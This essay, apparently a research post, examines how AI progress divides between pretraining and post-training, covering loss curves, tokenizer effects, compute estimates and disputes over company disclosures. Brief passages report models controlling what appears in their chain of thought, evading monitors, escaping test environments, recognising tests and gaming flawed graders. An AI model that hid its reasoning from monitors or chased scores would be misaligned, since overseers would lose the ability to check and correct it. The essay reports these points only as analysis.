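Microsoft's MAI-2 base model roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol's base model on the same text. This rules out the explanation that OpenAI's models did well mainly because they had picked up the habits of OpenAI's programmers, since another company's model should then have done much worse. The test therefore seems to measure skill with code in general, though perhaps little beyond that.

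Zvi also reports that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small, and that Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Sampling error alone is unlikely to produce that shape. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of σ, and the test has *N* independent tokens, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If per-token loss has a standard deviation of 2, an invented but plausible figure, the standard error is 0.002 on a test of a million tokens and 0.006 on a test of 100,000. The real error is larger because tokens from the same file resemble one another. But every model takes the same test, and a passage that is hard for one is usually hard for the others, so the test measures differences between models more precisely than the losses themselves. The fall of 0.14 since GPT-5.2 is therefore too large to be noise,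 though the order of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 could easily be due to chance.

A change of tokenizer could bend the curve in a way that more data wouldn't fix. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose that the test text is a million bytes long, and that the old tokenizer splits it into 250,000 tokens and the new one into 240,000. These counts are invented, but the losses are the published ones:

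| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 250,000 | 0.910 | 227,500 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4o | 240,000 | 0.904 | 216,960 | 0.313 |

Loss per token falls by less than 1%, but total loss over the text falls by nearly 5%. With the old tokenizer, GPT-4o's loss would have been about 0.868, a bigger improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4.5 appears to be. If the real token counts are similar, the tokenizer change explains part of the flat stretch in OpenAI's curve, and pretraining contributed more to progress in 2023 and 2024 than the curve suggests. If the new tokenizer produces more tokens, pretraining contributed less than it suggests. Neither case would affect the comparison between GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3, or the fall since GPT-5.3, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

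Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposes that companies report bits per byte, the last column of the table. This is the total loss in bits divided by the text's length in bytes, a length that is the same for every tokenizer. Companies would still need to measure the loss on the same text. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to OpenAI's evaluation set a special case, and a set that many developers hold is more likely to leak into training data.

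Even a perfectly measured loss is an average over text that people wrote, mistakes included. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers as saying that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. A model that predicts a common bug wherever programmers usually make it will have a lower loss than one that predicts the correct line. Raschka stresses that loss doesn't measure success at tasks, but is struck by how well it still tracks the performance users perceive. That impression covers OpenAI's whole curve, from GPT-3.5 to its latest models, while the exceptions Kaplan lists fall within a narrow part of it.

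### A limit on loss

Whether pretraining loss predicts capability matters in practice because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss "and other measurements". They would commit not to train past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to PYMNTS, he did not specify a first limit or a date.

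Kaplan's figures show how a limit on loss alone would have worked in early 2025. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, although o3 scored 12 points higher. A limit of 145 on the AECI would have stopped o3 and let GPT-4.5 through. A safety limit needs an upper bound on what permitted models can do, and loss gives only a lower bound. Loss is better suited to warning that a new base model is probably strong, even if it has had little post-training.

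Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit on loss. A developer could, for example, leave most code out of pretraining, report a poor loss on the code test, and teach the model to program afterwards. Faisal reports that a cap could more generally push companies towards smaller base models with heavier post-training. Kaplan warns that RL with flawed graders can directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Larger base models also did better in Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger base models do behave better, a limit that favors small ones would be counterproductive. But Kaplan adds that these scores are hard to interpret because models have become better at recognizing tests.

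Much of this criticism applies to a limit based on loss alone, which Pachocki didn't propose. He wants loss to be central because the same loss test can track models for years, while benchmarks stop being useful. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, thinks loss is at least a much better basis for limits than training compute, because much of the recent speed-up seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

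Loss may also be a better guide than the AECI to how much reasoning a model can do internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. This is the ability that worries Pachocki most, and Kaplan accepts that stronger base models have more of it. o3's gains, by contrast, depended heavily on long written reasoning. But post-training doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. Kaplan reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when asked to. He thinks developers can still catch specific misconduct, such as breaking out of a test environment, if they make separate monitoring models stronger as the main models grow.

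Instead of a loss limit, Kaplan proposes a capability score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors based inside the companies would check the results. But the capability score comes late. Developers know the loss when pretraining ends, before RL begins, but they can't score the finished model until staff could already be using it. Kaplan would therefore also have companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, an idea that Faisal links to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing the same concern about AI that improves itself.

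## How much training compute the recent models used

A developer can lower pretraining loss by using more operations or by getting more out of each one. If larger runs explain why the models of 2026 beat the trend, those runs should have used far more compute than earlier ones. Developers usually keep the figures secret, so for years the debate relied on outside estimates. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent runs had been smaller than outsiders thought.

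### Estimating a run from outside

The most direct method multiplies the number of chips *n*, the top speed of each chip *s*, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice *u* (the utilization), and the length of the run in seconds *t*:

$$C = n \times s \times u \times t$$

GPT-4 reportedly trained on 25,000 A100 chips for three months. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second, and three months is about 7.9 million seconds. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, the training run used about 2 × 10^25 operations.

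Chip speeds are public, but estimates of chip count, utilization and duration come from leaks, purchase announcements and the power supply of data centers. The compute estimate is the product of all four numbers, so their errors multiply. If each of the three uncertain numbers could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the result will typically be off by about a factor of two, and by 3.4 if all three errors are in the same direction. A worse mistake is to assume that a company uses all its chips for one run. With 250,000 H100s at 40% utilization, a company could perform about 8 × 10^26 operations in three months, but it may need most of those chips for experiments or customers.

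Training cost gives another estimate of compute. Assuming an H100 rents for a round $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilization, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. In early 2025, a writer treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model of that size. Willison (2025) includes the writer's correction, which says Anthropic told the writer that the model was not in the 10^26 class and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Under the same assumptions, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly what GPT-4 took.

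Outsiders can also work backwards from what a company charges. The cost of producing a token depends largely on the number of active weights, the ones each token passes through. An analyst takes the price, subtracts a guessed profit margin, and calculates how many active weights the chips could run at that cost. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token. If the developer uses *k* training tokens for each of *N* active weights, the run takes

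$$C = 6 \times N \times kN = 6kN^2$$

Because *N* is squared, overestimating it by half more than doubles the answer.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, had put the original pretraining run of the Claude Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov revised the guess after Anthropic's disclosure, in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The last row of the table applies the formula to both sets of assumptions:

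| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active weight | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training chips (H100 equivalents) | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Operations | 3.0 × 10^26 | 0.7 × 10^26 |

Anthropic's prices fit both versions, though for the smaller model Nesov has to assume that the chips serving customers run less efficiently than first thought. Even a detailed analysis of the hardware can therefore easily be off by a factor of four. Operation counts also depend on the number format, since an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Two runs that use the same chips for the same time can therefore differ twofold in their counts.

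### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

It is often easier to tell which of two models used more training compute than to estimate how much either used. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more than GPT-5, although the amounts were uncertain. For example, Epoch uses $200 million as an illustrative pretraining cost for GPT-4.5, but a footnote places the model only slightly below Grok 4, which Epoch thinks cost about $500 million.

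OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more compute for each whole-number generation of GPT than for the last. Continuing that pattern from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have put GPT-5 at 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

OpenAI broke the pattern mainly because post-training had become a much cheaper way to improve a model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, or to keep post-training a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Testing a new RL method also takes longer and costs more on a larger model. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a small model on a large one's outputs instead.

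The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites GPT-5 as an example of algorithmic progress because it beat GPT-4.5 on several benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions, while probably using less compute. So, at least in 2025, a company could improve its best model without a larger training run.

Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI would learn to post-train larger models and was about to get many more chips. It acknowledged that shortages of pretraining data or good RL tasks could limit training runs.

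OpenAI has since released several GPT-6 models, and their pretraining loss is consistent with the forecast. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 0.876 for GPT-4.5. But a more efficient run of the same size would also lower the loss, and OpenAI credits both research and compute. The pretraining loss of Anthropic's models also fell steeply in 2026, though most of its runs stayed under 10^26 operations, so a falling loss is weak evidence of a larger run.

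### What Anthropic disclosed

Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to a post on X by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. Kaplan's article on loss gave the same figure. McCandlish also said that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to 机器之心. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2012, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Growth at that rate from GPT-4 would give nearly 3 × 10^27 operations by April 2026, about 30 times the ceiling Anthropic gave for most of its models.

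Part of that gap exists because the largest runs often don't produce the best models. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating other companies' leading models.

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability to better algorithms. He says this is why total compute is now a much worse predictor of a model's ability than pretraining loss. He also suggests that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer that didn't limit its own pace might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. This is nearly the opposite of Epoch AI's forecast for OpenAI.

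backslashN reports that McCandlish clarified on X that the figure includes post-training. Heavy RL therefore can't be hiding behind a small pretraining number.

It is less clear which models are the exceptions. Anthropic released at least 11 Claude models in 2026, counting each Fable and its Mythos twin as one, and four of them belong to the Mythos class. All four could have exceeded 10^26 and the statement would still hold for the other seven. Nesov reads the statement this way, and thinks Opus 5.5 probably exceeded that level too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5 stayed below it. On that reading, Claude Opus 4.6 beat all of METR's trend lines with a training run of ordinary size, but Mythos Preview may have needed a larger one.

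Any figure for the increase is a guess. For the sake of argument, Nesov assumes that Claude Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about four times the revised figure for the Opus 4 series. Over the 11 months between the launches of Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, that would be growth of nearly fivefold a year, the historical rate for the largest runs. That rate would fit METR's finding that faster growth in compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic, though a larger run could still have caused a visible jump in capability when the model came out.

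Later models give clearer evidence of more efficient pretraining. 机器之心 lists a pretraining loss of 0.250 for Fable 5, released in June, and 0.243 for Opus 5.5, released in September. Opus 5.5 predicts text better even though it belongs to a smaller tier. Nesov infers that Anthropic found better pretraining methods between the two models and guesses that they had the same effect as about three times the compute. Longer training on more data could also explain some of the difference.

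Epoch AI has raised a general question about counting training compute: if a large model generates training data for a smaller one, should the smaller model's total include the compute that went into the larger? Nesov suspects that Anthropic improved Opus 4.8 partly by training it on the outputs of the Mythos 5 base model. A model like that might total 0.7 × 10^26 on its own, but including the larger model's compute would make the total about five times higher, well over the threshold.

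Anthropic chose 10^26 FLOPs as its reference point because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than that. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that a rule based on this figure alone misses some capable models. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'. Barnett (2025) had already warned that algorithmic progress could weaken attempts to govern AI by controlling compute.

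### Dividing growth between compute and efficiency

If compute per run grows fourfold in a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 24-fold.

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put models and benchmarks on one scale by a statistical method much like the one behind the ECI, without assuming in advance how ability grows with time or compute. As Epoch AI explains the next step, they combined the trend in ability with data on the compute behind each model. In simplified form, the analysis fits

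$$\text{ability} = a + b\,\ln C + c\,t$$

where *C* is training compute and *t* is time in years. The term *ct* is the improvement that arrives each year even if compute doesn't grow. To hold ability constant, a developer could cut ln *C* by *c*/*b* every year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of *e*^(*c*/*b*). Ho and colleagues' estimate of this factor is about six.

Because the gains multiply, a fair division uses logarithms. Fourfold growth is two doublings and sixfold growth is about 2.6, which makes 4.6 doublings in total. The share that comes from efficiency is

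$$\frac{\ln 6}{\ln 4 + \ln 6} = \frac{1.79}{3.18} \approx 56\%$$

The best models improved by about 0.6 units a year on Epoch AI's scale. On these assumptions, 0.34 of those units would come from efficiency and 0.26 from larger runs.

Both growth rates are uncertain, and the answer changes a good deal with them. A 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report* put efficiency growth at two- to sixfold a year, so six is at the top of that range. Ho and colleagues describe their own estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. As for compute, most leading models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its total, which is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year. The table gives efficiency's share of the growth in effective compute:

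| Growth in compute per run | Efficiency grows 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55-fold a year (most leading models after GPT-4, at most) | 61% | 71% | 80% |
| 4-fold | 33% | 44% | 56% |
| 5-fold (the largest runs) | 30% | 41% | 53% |

Kaplan's disclosure affects estimates of both compute growth and efficiency gains. If analysts have overestimated the compute of recent models, compute has grown more slowly than they thought and efficiency has improved faster. Suppose a new model matches the ability of one from two years earlier with an estimated 1/36 of the compute, which implies that efficiency improved sixfold a year. If the new model actually used a quarter of the estimated compute, it used 1/144 as much as the older model, and efficiency improved twelvefold a year.

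The choice of models can also inflate the estimate. If a company wastes compute reaching a new level of ability, the next company to reach it looks extremely efficient, even if the best developers already had the same methods.

"Efficiency" here includes every gain that more operations don't explain, including the gains from training models to reason. Epoch AI found that the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was about as large as an average year of progress, which on the assumptions above equals a 24-fold rise in effective compute. GPT-5 came only six months later and used fewer operations, so its efficiency must have been more than 24 times higher. OpenAI's pretraining didn't improve that much in six months. Nearly all of the rise came from post-training, which GPT-4.5 had received only in a much weaker form.

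### The compute behind better methods

The objection to all of these divisions is that companies also use compute to improve efficiency. To find a better network design or data filter, researchers train many models that they never release. Counting only the final run leaves out those experiments, so small final runs don't show that compute matters little. Kaplan makes the same point, calling compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need so much of it.

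Anthropic's spending supports him. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. About $2.4 billion of this went on serving customers, and the outlet estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use. A run of 10^26 operations, at the assumed price of $140 million, would take about 2% of the $5.9 billion, and ten would take less than a quarter. Anthropic doesn't publish how it divides the rest, some of which pays for staff to use Claude at work.

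OpenAI's spending followed a similar pattern. It spent roughly $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion probably went to experiments and unreleased models, according to a summary of Epoch AI's estimates on the Longterm Wiki.

If growth in experiment compute produced some of the efficiency gains, the 56% figure understates compute's contribution. Suppose that without that growth, efficiency would have improved threefold a year instead of sixfold. Experiment compute would then explain one of the 4.6 doublings and larger runs would explain two. Together, they would account for about 65% of the growth, even though the final runs would be the same.

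Whether this is realistic depends partly on how well small experiments predict the results of large runs, which Epoch AI treats as a key question in the debate over whether AI could improve itself very quickly through software alone. If an improvement found on a tiny model also works on a large one, researchers can test thousands of ideas with little compute. If the most important ideas can only be confirmed at close to full size, each discovery needs a large run, and a company with few chips will struggle to keep up, however clever its staff or AI agents are.

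Experiment compute could most easily explain the speed-up of 2026 if it had grown much faster than before. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* calculates that Anthropic's total compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that OpenAI's grows about threefold a year. Tom's Hardware's estimates of Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.9 billion a year later. On a logarithmic scale, fivefold growth is only 16% faster than fourfold, and some of the extra money went on higher chip prices. These figures are too coarse to rule out a sharper rise in experiment compute alone, but they show little sign of an increase large enough to explain the near doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR measured.

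## Why outsiders cannot yet divide the credit

Even exact compute figures for every model would not show how many points of a score came from pretraining and how many from post-training. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic and would remain if companies published everything they know. The rest arises because companies keep some information private, including most of the evidence behind METR's view that AI use caused the larger part of Anthropic's speed-up.

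### Two improvements that help each other

Suppose that a company develops a better base model and better post-training methods in the same year, then scores all four combinations of old and new on one index. The numbers are invented:

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 100 | 108 |
| New base model | 106 | 120 |

The company's best model has gained 20 points. Replacing the old base model first adds 6 points, and the new post-training then adds 14. Replacing the post-training first adds 8, and the new base model then adds 12. The gain credited to pretraining is therefore 6 or 12 points, and the gain credited to post-training is 14 or 8, depending on which is replaced first, even though every score in the table is correct. The fact that pretraining always happens before post-training doesn't settle which order to use, because the old model went through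 both stages too, and its parts can be replaced in either order.

The two improvements add a total of 14 points when made separately and 20 when made together. The extra 6 points come from combining them. A bonus like this is likely if a better base model succeeds more often during RL, because training then has more successes to reinforce. The interaction can also be negative. If both improvements mainly taught the model to catch its own mistakes, the combination might score only 110, and whichever improvement came second would seem to add very little.

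The usual compromise is to average each stage's contribution over the possible orders, a method the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a coalition's winnings. It gives pretraining 9 points and post-training 11. The method treats the two stages alike and its shares add up to 20, but most of the questions people ask call for other numbers. A company that can make only one improvement needs to compare 6 with 8. Someone considering a limit on pretraining needs the 12, because a company that had to keep its old base model would have reached 108 instead of 120. Removing the pretraining improvement from the finished model would lose 12 points, and removing the post-training improvement would lose 14, which are 60% and 70% of the gain.

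When a company launches a model, it usually publishes only one cell of this table, the 120. The 100 is available from its previous launch. Let *a* be the missing score for the new base model with the old post-training, and *b* the one for the old base model with the new post-training. The average credit for pretraining is then

$$\frac{(a-100)+(120-b)}{2}$$

The two published scores put no limit on *a* or *b*, so they fit almost any division:

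| New base model alone (*a*) | New post-training alone (*b*) | Credit to pretraining | Credit to post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 108 | 9 | 11 |
| 117 | 102 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 101 | 118 | 1.5 | 18.5 |

Real models differ from their predecessors in many more than two ways. If a company changes its data, network design, RL tasks, reasoning length and scaffold, there are 32 combinations of old and new components to test and 120 orders of adding the changes to average over.

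The closest public version of the table comes from OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 models. According to the AECI scores IT之家 reports, GPT-4.5's better base model added 10 points over GPT-4o, and o3's reasoning training added 22. The table lacks only a score for the two combined. If the gains add up, pretraining gets 10 of the 32 points, or 31%. If the combination added 48 points, pretraining would get 18 of them, or 38%, so its share changes surprisingly little. Outsiders have these three scores only because OpenAI sold a large model before it had worked out how to give it reasoning training. Nobody has published a comparable set for the models that beat the trend in 2026.

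Whether two improvements interact can depend on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour, a new base model alone raises it to two hours, new post-training alone raises it to three, and both together raise it to six. Pretraining then adds one hour if it comes first and three if it comes second, but it adds one doubling in either order. An outsider can't know in advance which scale removes the interaction, because finding it requires all four time horizons.

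The same problem affects estimates of AI's share. If other causes made Anthropic's progress 1.2 times as fast and AI made it 1.6 times as fast, which is roughly what METR's best guess implies, the combined pace is 1.92 times the old one. AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.92 (78%) if the other causes are counted first, but only 0.6 (65%) if AI is counted first. The missing measurement is Anthropic's pace in 2026 without AI tools, which nobody can now observe.

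### Clues about which models share a base

To fill in the table from public models, outsiders have to know which models share a base model. Companies seldom disclose this, so outsiders look for clues.

Model names are a poor guide to the size of a pretraining run. The name GPT-5 suggests a larger run than GPT-4.5's, but Transformer cites an estimate that it was smaller. If that is right, anyone who judged by the name would have wrongly credited pretraining for GPT-5's gains.

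Another clue is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model knows almost nothing because its training text ends there. A later cutoff may mean that the developer trained a new base model, or that it resumed pretraining an old one on recent text, which takes a small fraction of the compute of a full run. Two models of very different sizes can share a cutoff if the developer trained both on the same text. A model trained on another model's answers may also pick up facts from after its own cutoff.

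A change of tokenizer is better evidence of a new pretraining run. A language model's first layer has a separate set of weights for each token in its vocabulary, so a developer who changes the vocabulary usually has to pretrain again. OpenAI changed its tokenizer for GPT-4o, so that model almost certainly had a new base. Two models with the same tokenizer may still have different bases. Microsoft, for example, used OpenAI's tokenizer for its own MAI-2.

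GPT-4 and GPT-4o also show why pretraining loss, a newer clue, is weak evidence of whether two models share a base. Their losses are almost the same, but we know from the tokenizer that their base models are different. o3's loss is also very close to GPT-4o's, and its base could be GPT-4o's after a little more training or a new one with nearly the same loss.

Prices give some indication of how large a company's models are relative to others it sells at the same time. Understanding AI reported that in late 2024 Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its large model, Claude 3 Opus, $15 for its medium model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $4 for its small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Yet Anthropic said Sonnet beat the older Opus on several benchmarks. Given Sonnet's lower price, its advantage probably didn't come from size. It could have come from cleaner pretraining data, a better network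 design or better post-training, and outsiders can't tell which from the price.

### Help from an unreleased model

Companies can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. The public may never see the stronger model. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic kept back a strong model, Claude 3.5 Opus, to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but press reports said that Opus had disappointed.

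Lee, who writes Understanding AI, thinks both accounts could be true. Opus may have been good enough to teach a smaller model but not good enough to justify its own running costs. If Opus had been dramatically better than Sonnet, Anthropic could have sold it at a high price, since some customers were clearly willing to pay the $200 a month OpenAI had just started charging for the most powerful version of o1.

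If SemiAnalysis is right, some of Sonnet's improvement came from the pretraining of a model that outsiders never tested. Outsiders would see no change in Sonnet's own pretraining and credit the gain to post-training. If Anthropic had instead added text written by Opus to a later model's pretraining data, the same help would have looked like better pretraining, because the model would have received the text at an earlier stage of training.

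Larger models may have helped train smaller ones, which casts some doubt on the cleanest evidence for post-training. Kaplan's figures include three Sonnet models whose scores rose by 10 points while their loss hardly changed, but Opus reportedly helped improve the first of them. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 has the same weakness. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was using Orion, a large model later released as GPT-4.5, to generate data for its smaller models and judge their output. If o3 learned from Orion, some of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 came from the larger pretraining run, and the three known cells of the OpenAI table are not as separate as they look. Neither company has published enough to show whether the effect was large or trivial.

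### Where one stage ends and another begins

The split depends partly on where a developer draws the line between pretraining and post-training. Many developers now add a step between pretraining and fine-tuning, often called mid-training, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but on selected text such as textbooks, code and worked solutions. If this step adds 5 points to the finished model's score, a company that treats the model before the step as its base will credit them to post-training, while one that uses the model after the step will credit them to pretraining.

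The choice also affects loss figures. A mid-training step with a lot of code would lower the loss on OpenAI's test, which consists of code. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki writes that loss is hard to compare between companies partly because they train on different mixtures of data. He expects that they can find measures that transfer between companies if they commit to transparency.

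Companies also decide how much compute a model may use while it takes a test, and their announcements often leave this out. Ord estimated that letting a model reason three times longer helps about as much as ten times the RL compute. An outsider who sees a higher score but doesn't know the token allowance therefore can't tell whether it came from a much larger RL run or a larger allowance. Allowing repeated attempts has a similar effect. If a program can pick out the correct answer, a model that solves a problem in 20% of single attempts will solve it 89% of the time when given ten.

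Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. That figure is rough, but if it is anywhere near right, an impressive internal result may be due as much to the compute used on that problem as to pretraining or post-training.

### Scores too imprecise to divide

Better measurement would be necessary even if a company allowed outsiders to test all four combinations. In the invented table, the credit for pretraining minus the credit for post-training simplifies to *a* − *b*, which is 106 − 108, or −2. Anthropic gives margins of about four points either way on its recent AECI scores. If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin on their difference is

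$$\sqrt{4^2+4^2} \approx 5.7$$

So the gap between the two stages would be −2, give or take 5.7, and the tester couldn't tell which had contributed more. Errors that affect both models alike would cancel, which narrows the margin, but the margin would have to shrink by about two thirds before the tester could tell. Time horizons are even less precise for recent models, because METR's suite has too few tasks that they fail.

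Testers also don't always get the finished model. METR tested an early copy of Mythos Preview that was apparently weaker than the version Anthropic launched. A copy saved partway through post-training has the new base model but only part of the new post-training, so its score should fall between the two cells in the bottom row of the table. Treating that copy as the finished model gives post-training too little credit.

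Short test periods are another limit. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had four weeks to assess the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their unedited chains of thought. That suited METR's aim of judging how likely the companies' agents were to act against their developers' wishes, but dividing the credit for progress requires a series of models and a record of what changed between them.

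### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR's autumn assessment covered such a record. METR saw the history of efficiency in pretraining and RL, data on how well Anthropic used its chips and training data, and forecasts for a future model. An outsider would need roughly this information to estimate the missing cells.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the speed-up will continue. According to KSL, the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates of the acceleration.

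In the spring report, by contrast, METR could say that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. A likely reason is that the two reports addressed different questions. A company can let evaluators describe how its agents misbehave without revealing how it trains them, but explaining why its models are improving so quickly would mean describing its most valuable methods.

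Anthropic said it removed the details because they could speed up other developers. In the statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce, McCandlish calls this a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because faster rivals would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he thinks the company made the right decision and says it is still weighing the pros and cons.

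METR says that readers can't assess the evidence themselves, reconcile it with other sources or reach their own conclusions, so they have to rely on METR's judgment far more than it considers ideal for a question this important. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. In its companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR says it could describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

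Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. They had the best access, so secrecy can't be the only obstacle. They were trying to infer causes from the records of a company that had changed many things at once, which is the same problem as in the invented table, but with far more than four cells.

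McCandlish's argument also applies better to training methods than to loss curves. Rivals can copy a new method, but they can learn much less from a loss curve about how a company got ahead than about how far ahead it is. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish its curve because competitors would see more clearly where the company stands, but had decided that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin then suspected that METR's unredacted report contained the same figures for Claude, and argued that OpenAI's decision showed they couldn't be so commercially sensitive. Zvi thought securities law might keep Anthropic quiet until 14 December because the company had just had its initial public offering, but Kaplan published a loss curve on 4 December.

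Each company has so far released the figures that suit its own policy proposal. OpenAI, which wants limits based partly on loss, published loss figures. Anthropic, which prefers scores taken after post-training, published cases in which loss ranked models wrongly. The figures may all be accurate, but they aren't a neutral sample.

### Disclosures and experiments that would settle it

The most useful disclosure would be a benchmark score for each new base model. Most agent benchmarks don't work on a raw base model, but companies could first give every base model the same light fine-tuning, as researchers have already done with open models. The scores would be rough because a fixed recipe suits some base models better than others, but unlike loss, they would measure pretraining in the same units as the finished model's scores.

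To fill in the missing cells, a company would have to give its old base model the new post-training and its new base model the old post-training. That means two extra post-training runs. When post-training cost 1% as much as pretraining, these runs would have added about 2% to the cost of making the model. If the two stages cost the same, the extra runs double it. As RL grew, the results of this experiment became more interesting, but the experiment also became expensive.

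Companies could run this experiment on their smallest models, or stop the extra RL runs early. Stopping at a tenth of the usual length would cut the added cost from 100% to 10%. The results might not carry over, since a large base model may gain more from RL than a small one, or a long run may reveal a difference that a short one misses. Companies probably have partial results already, because it makes sense to try a new method on an existing model before using it in a full run.

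Anyone comparing the old and new base models would also have to decide what counts as the same post-training. A network with four times as many active weights needs about four times the compute to produce each attempt, so the comparison can match compute or the number of attempts, but not both. A careful report would give results for each choice. A set of problems that suited the old base model may also be too easy for the new one.

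Loss figures would be more useful if companies measured them on a shared set of text and reported bits per byte, as Suleyman proposed. A neutral body could keep the text secret and regularly replace it with writing more recent than any model's cutoff. Separate results for code, mathematics and ordinary prose would show when a gain came only from extra code in the training mix. Zvi argues that companies needn't wait for a common test, because the change in loss between models in the same family matters most at first.

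Companies could also divide their compute figures by stage, which would reveal their priorities but not their methods. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations covers pretraining and post-training together. A model that used 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 1 × 10^25 for RL would look the same as one that used 3 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. Separate figures for mid-training and for the compute that larger models used to generate training data would show how much distillation took place.

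None of these figures would measure how much AI helps with research, because measuring that requires people inside the company. Outsiders' access is improving. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. This arrangement is separate from the autumn assessment.

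Outsiders still cannot see the architecture of frontier models. This makes the credit harder to divide, because a better architecture is one of the main ways to improve pretraining without more compute.

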